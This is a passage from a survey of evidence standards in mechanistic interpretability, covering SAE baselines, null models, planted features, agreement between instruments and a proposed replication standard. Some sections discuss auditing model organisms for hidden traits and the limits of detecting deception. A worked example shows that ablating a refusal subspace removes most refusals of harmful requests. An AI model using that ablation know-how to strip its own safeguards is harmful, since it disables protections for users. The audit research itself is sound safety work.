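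| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

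According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predict activations. But the probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline achieved both.

The appendix reports significance tests for two SAE architectures at three places in two models, with five versions of the baselines and three seeds. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The gap was therefore not significant in 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, which is nearly a third, though Korznikov and colleagues describe it as roughly a quarter. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence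 that two SAEs are equally good.

Many of those 19 comparisons involve the soft-frozen decoder, which was never significantly worse than trained SAEs on editing and was worse on probing in only two of six cases. Trained SAEs beat the completely frozen baselines in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. The interpretation of these results therefore depends largely on how random the soft-frozen decoder is. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to it. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 with that feature.

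Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of pointing along a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 with the same kind of random directions completely frozen, so even a small learned component seems to help.

The frozen decoder has a similar limitation as a baseline, because its encoder was still trained, and probing and automatic descriptions use only the latent activations that the encoder produces. With the encoder frozen instead, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The baselines show convincingly that good scores do not validate the decoder's directions, but not that an SAE which had learned nothing would score as well.

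### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had not corrected for the number of spots they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false positives, and proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that must outperform an explicit null model.

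The test runs the same method on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper tries this on linear probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers ended up clearly above the random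 ones.

A random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from labelled examples that "dreadful" indicates a negative review. The sentiment result therefore removes the evidence that BERT's layers made sentiment easier to read, but it does not refute the claim that the information is present.

The null model has to suit the claim. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This suits a claim that individual neurons are special, but it would be useless for a linear probe, which can read rotated activations equally well. Shuffling the labels would detect a probe that only memorises, but not one that reads word identity from a random network.

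An explanation that beats a null model is also not necessarily the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* again uses the OR rule as its example, with two nodes that each copy the input. Either node alone reproduces every output, so only an intervention reveals that both matter. If the input is 0 and we set the first node to 1, the output becomes 1, but a circuit containing only the second node predicts 0. The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. If several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

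### Planted features

A negative control cannot show whether an instrument misses features, so researchers also need data whose features they chose themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations built from 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and others form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its general parent is.

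They call this a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so an SAE that fails where this is true by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. No architecture they tried recovered the features perfectly. One type, which picks latents one after another, reconstructed activations well by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the features.

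Researchers can also use planted features to test the benchmarks that compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scored 35 SAEs trained on this data, along with a perfect dictionary made of the 4,096 most common features. As a negative control, it included tasks about features too rare for an SAE of that size to cover. Probing with a few latents did well. With 16 latents, on concepts that combined covered and uncovered features, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones. On the negative controls, the correlation was weak or slightly negative.

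Two other benchmarks failed. One removes the latents most closely tied to a class and checks whether only performance on that class drops. At its usual setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03 on covered features and +0.42 on the negative control, the reverse of what it should be. The other removes latents tied to a misleading attribute and checks whether a biased classifier improves. It ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Researchers could not have detected this error on a language model, because they have no perfect dictionary to compare against.

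Results on planted features can still depend on how the features are planted. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three features, while a plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of all the features. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three architectures recovered 7% to 9%.

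Their results on real activations don't justify their conclusion that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data. They base it on TopK's frozen baselines again coming close to the trained SAE, but they measured this with the same scores they had argued cannot detect whether an SAE has found the true features.

The same planted data can produce different rankings of SAE architectures. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from their first few latents alone. Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka SAEs had the worst recovery of four architectures. The two groups measured recovery differently and used different settings, so choices about the instrument can affect the ranking even when the right answer is known.

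Artificial activations contain features but no computation, so to test claims about algorithms, researchers can use a network with a known program. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The hand-built XOR network that exposed the cross-layer transcoder's shortcut is a simpler network of this kind. Such networks are unusually tidy, though. Tracr stores each variable in its own dimensions, so an instrument can pass a test on a Tracr network even if it can't handle superposition.

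### Certifying that a feature was recovered

Researchers usually count a planted feature as recovered if some latent's cosine similarity with it reaches a threshold. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, prove guarantees that this result will hold after a given change to the dictionary. The basic idea is that, for unit-length directions, moving a latent by a distance e changes its similarity with any feature by at most e. A feature recovered at 0.9 with a threshold of 0.8 therefore still counts as recovered if its latent moves by less than 0.1.

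The same arithmetic suggests why the guarantees are so hard to use. With a threshold of 0.8, the margin cannot exceed 0.2, so a guarantee applies only if the old and new latents have a similarity above 0.98. Latents from different seeds usually count as matching at a similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to a distance of 0.77.

In Tajfar and Tajfar's experiments, the certificates were never wrong, but they gave no useful guarantee about any feature when the two dictionaries came from separate training runs, or even from different points in the same run. With the usual threshold, 55% of the features changed status across three seeds, although the average similarity moved by at most 0.0054. A count of recovered features can therefore miss large changes in which features are recovered. The experiments used toy models and synthetic dictionaries. Checking recovery requires knowing the true features,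 so the check can't be used directly on a language model.

### Models trained to have a known trait

Researchers can get closer to real conditions by training a language model to have a chosen trait and testing whether an instrument finds it. Such models are called model organisms. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 model organisms from two open models with about a billion parameters each. The traits, all harmless, were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

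They instilled each trait in seven ways, including training on example conversations, on documents describing the trait, and on pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic version, they altered part of the data from the base model's original preference training and repeated that stage. They adjusted the training so that versions of a trait showed it about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points of the realistic version.

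Even so, the training method greatly affected how easily the instruments detected a trait. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret, while the ranking of the other methods changed with the trait, the base model and the instrument. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family where this was tested, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation.

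They trained another 96 models on the outputs of models that already had a trait. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones. Diluting the training data with unrelated text had no consistent effect, although earlier work had found that it made traits harder to detect.

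These detection rates affect how much a failed search should reassure an auditor. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden trait, and the oracle never raises a false alarm. If the oracle detects 41.1% of traits, finding nothing lowers the probability to 37%. If it detects 16.3%, the probability falls only to 46%. The auditor cannot tell which rate applies without knowing which model organisms the audited model resembles.

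Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they found so little usable signal. The instruments they kept generally worked best when the altered model could be compared with the original. Kassem and colleagues' test of crosscoders on altered models also used this comparison, and the narrow changes in those models may be easier to find than traits that arise gradually in ordinary training.

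### From planted answers to real models

We usually learn more when an instrument fails to find a planted answer than when it succeeds. If an SAE misses simple directions in data made of simple directions, the problem will probably persist on a language model. Finding them shows only that the SAE works when its assumptions hold. Other planted data can break those assumptions. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs recovered a planted plane but learned different latents for it.

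Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have some evidence that their artificial data are realistic, because the data reproduce patterns already seen in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs having good latents despite poor reconstruction. But these patterns concern which SAEs do better than others, not what share of a language model's features any SAE recovers. Comparisons can also be fragile, as the correlation between the misleading-attribute benchmark and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the data.

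Model organisms have real activations, but researchers plant only a behaviour in them. They know that the model brings up submarines, but not which directions or circuit make it do so. An instrument could therefore detect the trait and still be wrong about the mechanism. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each instrument on organisms made in many ways, including the students, and matching how strongly they show the trait. Their largest models had about a billion parameters and their traits were benign, so they did not test whether the same methods would find deception in a much larger model.

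## Which result to believe when instruments agree or disagree

Planted answers show how often an instrument is right under known conditions. On a real model, researchers have to combine results from several imperfect instruments, some of which share faults. Philosophers of science and psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, and much of their advice applies to interpretability.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

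Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of detecting or deriving it lead to the same answer. Suppose four routes to a conclusion each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another. If any one route is enough, all four fail only once in 10,000 cases. If the conclusion needs all four as successive steps, the argument holds only 66% of the time. A circuit study is often a chain of this kind, because it relies on a dictionary, an estimate of influence, a pruning threshold and a set of labels.

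The best-known example is in Hacking's *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, which describes small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but a fluorescence microscope showed them in exactly the same arrangement. The two microscopes rely on unrelated physical processes, so it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. The platelets lay on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, which let the researchers compare the same spot in both images. The grid was also a positive control, because its makers had drawn it at a large size and shrunk it, and almost any kind of microscope shows the letters as drawn.

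Agreement between two instruments can make a claim more probable than a single result does. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each instrument gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8/0.2), so one positive raises the probability to 80%. If the instruments' errors are independent, two positives are 16 times as likely if the claim is true (4 × 4), which raises the probability to 16/17, or 94%.

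Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, point out that this multiplication is valid only if the results are independent once we hold fixed whether the claim is true. Using different techniques does not guarantee this independence. In their example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. Blond hair and type A blood are each found in 60% of those suspects and 40% of the others, so evidence that the murderer has one of these traits raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so evidence of both lowers that probability to 33%.

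### When instruments share a fault

The more common problem is that all the methods share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw what looked like a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, under both electron and light microscopes. Most now think that sample preparation created it. A conclusion can still be true when the methods share a step. Stegenga and Menon also describe a 1944 study in which six kinds of test indicated that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. All six used the same purified sample, which critics suspected of containing protein. The conclusion was right, but the agreement was weaker evidence for it than agreement among six independent tests would have been.

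Suppose the two instruments share a fault, so that the second repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise gives an independent result. Both are then positive with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if it is false. The ratio is 6, so the probability that the claim is true is 86%, only slightly above the 80% from one instrument.

Agreement among many instruments can even be weaker evidence than agreement among a few. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and there is a 10% chance that all the instruments share a wrong assumption that makes them give a positive result whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise they are independent and right 80% of the time. Three positives out of three then raise the probability of the claim to 84%, but ten out of ten raise it only to 66%. Ten independent instruments of this quality would all be right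 only 11% of the time, so complete agreement suggests a common fault.

In interpretability, the shared assumptions differ by family:

| Family | What its members usually share | An agreement this could produce | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | Sparsity, and sums of fixed directions | Several dictionaries split a circle into separate concepts | Study the geometry of the raw activations |
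| Probes | Labels and training texts | Several probes detect a correlated property | Change only that property in the text |
| Interventions | Prompts, and often the metric | Several patching methods find a component that matters only for one sentence template | Use new prompts and another metric |

In Wimsatt's example from biology, mathematical models by many researchers seemed to agree that natural selection between groups is rarely important. A review of twelve models found five unrealistic assumptions that each biased the results against group selection, and every model made at least three of them. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* states that a result that survives changes to one assumption does not depend on that assumption, but a false assumption common to all the models could still be responsible for the result.

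For probes, the labels are a common source of error. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained several kinds of linear probe to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and of the food matched 90% of the time. For one model, nine probes were statistically as accurate as the best, but changing only a review's opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between scores for good and bad service. When the two opinions were uncorrelated in training, the most accurate probes' scores moved by 2% to 28% of the gap. Accuracy cannot reveal this fault because a score can depend on the food and still separate good service from bad. For example, if T is 1 for good service and N is 1 for good food, and each is 0 otherwise, the score T + 0.5N ranks every review with good service above every review with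 bad service.

Faults can also pass from one family of instruments to another. A steering experiment that uses a probe's direction depends on the labels the probe was trained on, and an attribution graph inherits the sparsity of the dictionary it is built from. So a probe and a steering experiment that uses its direction are not independent instruments.

One practical response is to choose the next instrument based on which explanation it could rule out. If three SAEs agree, a fourth does little to rule out a bias in their common objective, but a test on raw activations might. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses the limits of a philosophical account that treats robustness as this kind of explanatory reasoning. Joshi and colleagues note that whether methods converge is a different question from whether any of them recovers the true factors, and probably an easier one.

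### A matrix of concepts and instruments

Psychologists can detect faults that methods share by measuring several traits at once. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, measure each trait by each of several methods and correlate all the scores. Measurements of the same trait should agree across methods, and should agree more with one another than with measurements of other traits.

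Suppose we score many texts for three concepts with a probe, an SAE latent and an ablation. The ablation score is how much removing the concept's direction changes a relevant output. This gives nine sets of scores and 36 correlations. In the invented results below, the middle three columns compare two instruments on the same concept:

| Concept | Probe and latent | Probe and ablation | Latent and ablation | Highest correlation with another concept, different instrument | Highest correlation with another concept, same instrument |
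|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Harmful topic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

French passes every comparison. The refusal scores agree across instruments, but suppose the 0.75 comes from the probe. Then the probe's refusal scores agree more with its own harmful-topic scores than with the refusal scores from any other instrument, perhaps because most of the refused requests in its training data were harmful. The harmful-topic scores agree across instruments no better than they agree with refusal scores from a different instrument, so they may be measuring refusal. We could not have learned this by studying harmful topics alone. Campbell and Fiske also recommend checking that the concepts have the same pattern of correlations under every instrument.

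Real data can look much worse. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

They also describe independence as a matter of degree. Agreement measures reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different. By this standard, a match between two seeds is evidence of reliability, while a match between a dictionary and a probe trained on unrelated data is closer to evidence of validity.

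Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that raw correlations mix measurement error with real disagreement, so a noisy instrument can look invalid. They first estimate and remove the error, then test the comparisons statistically. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes a stricter account of validity, which requires that the concept cause the scores. Correlations do not show this, but editing a text to change one property, as Klein did, comes closer to testing it.

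### How much of a result comes from the instrument

Variance decomposition divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied it to language models' stated preferences. The study examined only behaviour, but the method would also work for activations. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, using five prompt formats and five repetitions of each. The formats included a choice between two outcomes and a request to value one outcome in terms of another.

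Let V₁ be the variance from differences between models' rankings of the outcomes that persist across formats, V₂ the variance from differences that change with the format, and V₃ the variance between repetitions. The share of the differences between models that depends on the instrument is

V₂ / (V₁ + V₂) = 0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6%

Noise alone would give a share above zero. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies in which the format made no difference, and the share was below 36.5% in 95% of them. With n formats and r repetitions, the reliability of a model's ranking is

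V₁ / (V₁ + V₂/n + V₃/nr)

which was 0.348 for this study. Doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.378, but doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. That projection assumes the new formats vary as much as the old ones did, and these fell into families. Choosing between outcomes and predicting one's own choice gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), while the choice format had a correlation of −0.29 with one that described costs in words. Hung could not completely exclude a scoring error in that last format.

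The 87.6% also comes from only five of the eight models, because the others gave too many unusable answers. It measures only how models differ, so if every model truly had the same preferences, V₁ would be zero even with perfect instruments. Human oversight was the only one of the 15 outcomes on which models differed reliably, with a reliability of 0.894.

For internals, the outcomes could be concepts, the formats could be probes, dictionaries and interventions, and the repetitions could be training seeds. Noël has used a similar decomposition to measure how much dictionaries disagree about ablation effects. Researchers could use the result to decide whether to add seeds or new kinds of instrument, but not to determine which instrument is right.

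### Five questions for a disagreement

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the field lacks a general logic for moving from results to mechanistic claims. For disagreements, the disputes that researchers have resolved suggest asking, in this order:

1. Did the instruments test the same claim?
2. Could each of them have detected it?
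3. Does one instrument's training loss predict the discrepancy?
4. Does a coarser claim survive?
5. Which account predicts the results of new interventions?

Many disagreements between instruments are resolved once we see that the instruments test different kinds of claim, as a probe and an ablation do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly warns that a latent's usefulness in a classifier does not show what the original model computes.

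When instruments test the same claim, a negative result is weaker evidence if the instrument that gave it often misses things. Suppose a probe that is right 80% of the time finds a concept, and a dictionary has no latent for it. If the dictionary has no false alarms and the 83% miss rate estimated from the Othello board, the missing latent lowers the probability that the concept is present only from 80% to 77%. Counting votes would wrongly treat this as a tie. One reliable instrument can even outweigh a majority of less reliable ones. If an instrument that is right 95% of the time gives a positive result and two independent instruments that are right 60% of the time give negative results, the claim still has an 89% chance of being true.

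It is easy to blame a discrepancy on a training loss after the fact, so the explanation should predict where the missing concept will be, and changing the blamed part of the loss should remove the discrepancy. The crosscoder repair met both conditions. The case against cross-layer transcoders is less complete, because a shortcut in a language model's graph could come from the transcoder or from the model itself.

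A coarser claim can hold even when neither detailed claim does. Wimsatt explains that this is common because many detailed states correspond to one coarse state, so most changes of detail leave the coarse description true. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes limited to about ten latents from several kinds of SAE recovered most of the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation. The claim that these latents together carry the concept can therefore hold even when the claim that a particular latent is the concept fails. The coarser claim still has to rule something out, which a claim about a subspace that fills most of the activation space does not do.

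New interventions are most useful where the accounts predict different results. Hu and colleagues describe a neuroscience example in which activity in both halves of a mouse's brain predicts its next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This showed that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. For very small networks, researchers can also compare accounts by using each one to prove how accurate the network is.

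### Applying the questions to the six kinds of claim

| Claim | A typical disagreement | What should decide it | When it stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe succeeds, but no latent matches | The dictionary's miss rate, and whether the probe tracks a correlated property | No available texts separate the concept from its correlates |
| Unit | Two dictionaries divide a concept differently | Whether an intervention affects the proposed parts differently; otherwise, claim only the shared subspace | Both divisions predict interventions equally well |
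| Location | A probe and patching point to different layers | Whether both tested use of the information; then patching with matched prompts and metrics | The peak moves under equally defensible settings |
| Causal role | Zero ablation has an effect and mean ablation does not | What signal each replacement removes, and whether backup components respond | No replacement separates losing the signal from damage |
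| Algorithm | One account uses a lookup table and another a rotation | An intervention or a pattern of errors on which they differ | Nobody has run such a test, or the accounts predict the same result |
| Difference | A crosscoder finds a concept in one model, but a probe finds it in both | Direct tests on both models, then a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule | The concept may have moved to a direction that the tests do not cover |

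A claim is undetermined when suitable instruments disagree about it, no known bias explains the disagreement, and no completed test favours either account. If two equally reliable instruments give opposite results, the claim is as probable as it was before either was used, so the researcher has no reason to prefer the more familiar instrument. A claim can also be undetermined when instruments agree, if a bias they share would have produced the same agreement. In both cases, only the disputed level of detail is undetermined. For example, how GPT-J combines two numbers is undetermined, but there is good evidence that it represents them with something close to a helix.

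Some undetermined claims need only an experiment that nobody has run, while others need different data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that promotes masculine words. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects males" fit equally well, and collecting more such sentences won't change that. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two explanations. If two explanations made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, no experiment could distinguish them, and the researcher should claim only what they have in common.

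## A replication standard for mechanistic claims

It is hard to work out why two studies disagree if each reports a single analysis and omits the others the researchers tried. Several groups have proposed rules that would help, but each set of rules covers only part of the problem.

### Existing proposals

Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. The abstract would state whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it, and a numbered section would list the assumptions. For each assumption, researchers would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and discuss how their conclusions would change if it failed. For the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, one assumption is that patching does not activate a parallel pathway. Makelov and colleagues later raised the concern that it might.

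None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit included a test that could have refuted its claim, and five treated a good validation score as causal support. In the audit of 30 abstracts, 19 or 26 did the same, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders. Their proposal would make hidden assumptions easier to find, but a study could satisfy it with only one dictionary and one seed.

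Disclosure also needs checking. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues note in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that reviewers at machine learning conferences rarely verify reproducibility checklists. They used an AI agent to examine 100 papers from one conference. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) want researchers to report how closely dictionaries from different seeds agree. They pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one and average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. This score reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but the most frequently active latents averaged 0.96 and the rarest 0.51, so a score for the whole dictionary is a poor guide to any particular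 latent.

Song and colleagues also suggest using consistency between runs as a stand-in for accuracy, because the two rose together during training on artificial data. But when they gave a dictionary twice as many latents as there were features, its similarity to the true features was 0.95, while its similarity to dictionaries from other runs was 0.77. Runs can also agree on inaccurate features if they all share the bias of their training objective.

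Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. The platform would preserve findings that now get lost in forum threads and private messages. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, as biologists did when they agreed on the minimum information to report for microarray experiments. Lan and colleagues deliberately leave the specific rules to the community, so readers would still need criteria for deciding whether a claim has passed enough tests.

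Another approach is to run the code as part of review. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to do this and tested it on 30 interpretability studies, 20 of them produced by AI agents. More than 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found, and 51 that they missed. In one study, it measured a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, because the original analysis had used only some of the examples. Agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% when the evaluator could not run the code. However, the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one was assigned to each study.

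Rerunning code reproduces an instrument's bias along with its result. For example, an exact rerun of the L1 crosscoder on Gemma would have produced the same false chat-only latents.

Barez and colleagues come closest to a complete standard. They evaluate a finding on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the finding explains, its stability, its causal validity, and whether it helps people understand the model. Under their protocol, researchers would define success at the start, vary seeds and settings, compare the components they identify with an equal number of random ones, and report all five dimensions. The protocol does not require them to fix the list of settings before they know the results, or to run a test in which the answer has been planted. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack theoretical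 grounding and that a full evaluation could take too many resources for large studies.

### A proposed standard

The following eight steps are a proposal that combines these ideas with the evidence from earlier sections. They are not established practice.

1. State the claim, its kind and its level of detail.
2. List the defensible instruments and settings in advance.
3. Retrain the instrument with several seeds.
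4. Add an instrument that does not share the main assumption.
5. Run a negative and a positive control.
6. Compare the result with a cheap baseline that changes the activations by the same amount.
7. Predict the result of a new intervention.
8. Report the whole spread of results, including failures.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a researcher trains a TopK SAE with 64 active latents on layer 14 of a chat model, where activations have 2,000 dimensions. Latent 4,102 is active on harmful requests. The researcher replaces each activation's component along this latent's direction with that component's average on harmless requests, and the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests falls from 96% to 40%. They conclude that "this latent drives refusal".

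### Writing down the claim and the plan

The word "drives" combines a claim about causal role with a claim that the latent is a unit of the model. It also needs a size. The researcher defines the effect as the share of refusals prevented:

effect = (refusal rate before − refusal rate after) / refusal rate before

The original effect is (96 − 40)/96, or 58%. The researcher defines "drives" as an effect of at least 50% and decides that the claim covers refusals in general.

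The plan also includes a coarser claim to test if the first one fails, that the five most relevant latents together span a subspace with an effect of at least 50%. Choosing this fallback in advance matters because almost any failed claim can be weakened until it passes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly argues that a claim that misses a numerical threshold set beforehand "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

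Next, the researcher lists the settings to vary: 15 new dictionaries (five seeds at each of three sparsity levels, with 32, 64 or 128 active latents), two replacement values (the average on harmless requests, or the value from a random harmless request), two sets of harmful requests, and two ways of judging whether an answer is a refusal. This gives 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120 specifications. The researcher excludes the original dictionary because its latent was noticed partly for its large effect.

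All 120 specifications measure the same quantity. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) treats this as a basic requirement, since a spread of results is hard to interpret if the analyses answer different questions. The researcher therefore leaves out the logit of the word "Sorry", which could fall while the refusal rate stayed the same.

The plan needs a rule for choosing latents that works in every dictionary, because latent 4,102 exists only in the first one. The researcher will rank latents by the difference between their average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The main test uses the top latent and the fallback uses the top five.

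It makes sense to vary the settings most likely to change the claim, which may not be the ones that most change the circuit or dictionary. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variance in log circuit size, but the claim depended most on the metric.

Some researchers already plan this way. Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome, and recorded changes to the plan in an append-only file. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes decision rules written before its follow-up analyses were run, reports the outcomes without editing those rules, and lists the unplanned analyses.

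### Seeds, instruments, controls and baselines

Of the five new dictionaries with the original sparsity, three contain a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to latent 4,102. In the other two, the top latent responds only to some topics, such as weapons. The results over the whole grid are:

| Result | Top latent | Top five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications with an effect of at least 50% | 66 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
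| Median effect | 52% | 68% |
| Range | 12% to 74% | 41% to 80% |

The original claim fails because the latent does not reliably recur and a single latent prevents half of refusals in only 55% of the specifications. The fallback claim does much better, and its six failures all come from one dictionary with 32 active latents.

A coarser claim is not necessarily more stable. Mahale's coarsest statement had only two possible versions, yet 39.5% of pairs of analyses disagreed about it. The fallback claim's test is also easier to pass because it replaces five directions instead of one, so its controls must also replace five.

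All 15 dictionaries assume sparsity, so the researcher adds an instrument that does not: a difference of means, which is the average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones. The researcher computes it from pairs of requests on the same topic, one refused and one answered, so that it does not rely on the labels used to rank the latents. When this direction is scaled to unit length, its projection onto the span of the five latents has length 0.83 on average. The expected length for a random direction is about √(5/2,000), or 0.05. The two instruments therefore largely agree, although they share a layer and a method of intervention.

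For a negative control, the researcher shuffles the harmful and harmless labels 100 times and picks five latents each time. The largest effect is 9%, far below 68%. For a positive control, the researcher trains ten copies of the model to refuse requests about a harmless topic, such as chess, and applies the whole procedure to each. It finds a subspace that prevents at least half of the planted refusals in eight of the ten copies, so the procedure can find a cause of refusal but sometimes misses one.

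The baseline comparison has to use changes of equal size, because a larger change to the activations can do more damage for reasons unrelated to refusal. Replacing the five-latent component moves an activation by an average distance of 6.0, while replacing the difference-of-means component moves it by 4.5. The researcher therefore applies the first change at 75% strength:

| Change of average length 4.5 | Effect |
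|---|---|
| Five latents | 57% |
| Difference of means | 71% |
| Random directions | 3% |

The difference of means needs less computation than the dictionary and works better. This does not count against the claim about the model, because both methods affect refusal far more than random directions do. But it removes one reason for using the dictionary, and the difference of means is the better choice for anyone who only wants to control refusals. The same calculation can serve as both the independent instrument and the baseline, so these two steps take less work than they seem to.

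### A new prediction and a full report

So far, the claim fits the data the researcher used to develop it. The next step is to predict the results of new interventions, preferably ones for which rival accounts imply different results. The researcher predicts that copying the five-latent component from harmful requests into harmless ones will make the model refuse at least half of the harmless requests. The researcher also predicts that replacing the component will prevent at least half of the refusals unrelated to harm, such as refusals to give today's weather when the model has no access to it.

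The first prediction succeeds, since the model refuses 64% of the harmless requests, but the second fails, with an effect of only 8%. The subspace is therefore not a general mechanism for refusal. It might represent harmfulness or a decision to refuse harmful requests. To find out which, the researcher could replace the component and ask the model to classify requests as harmful or harmless. If its accuracy didn't drop, a decision to refuse would be the more likely explanation.

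The claim that survives is:

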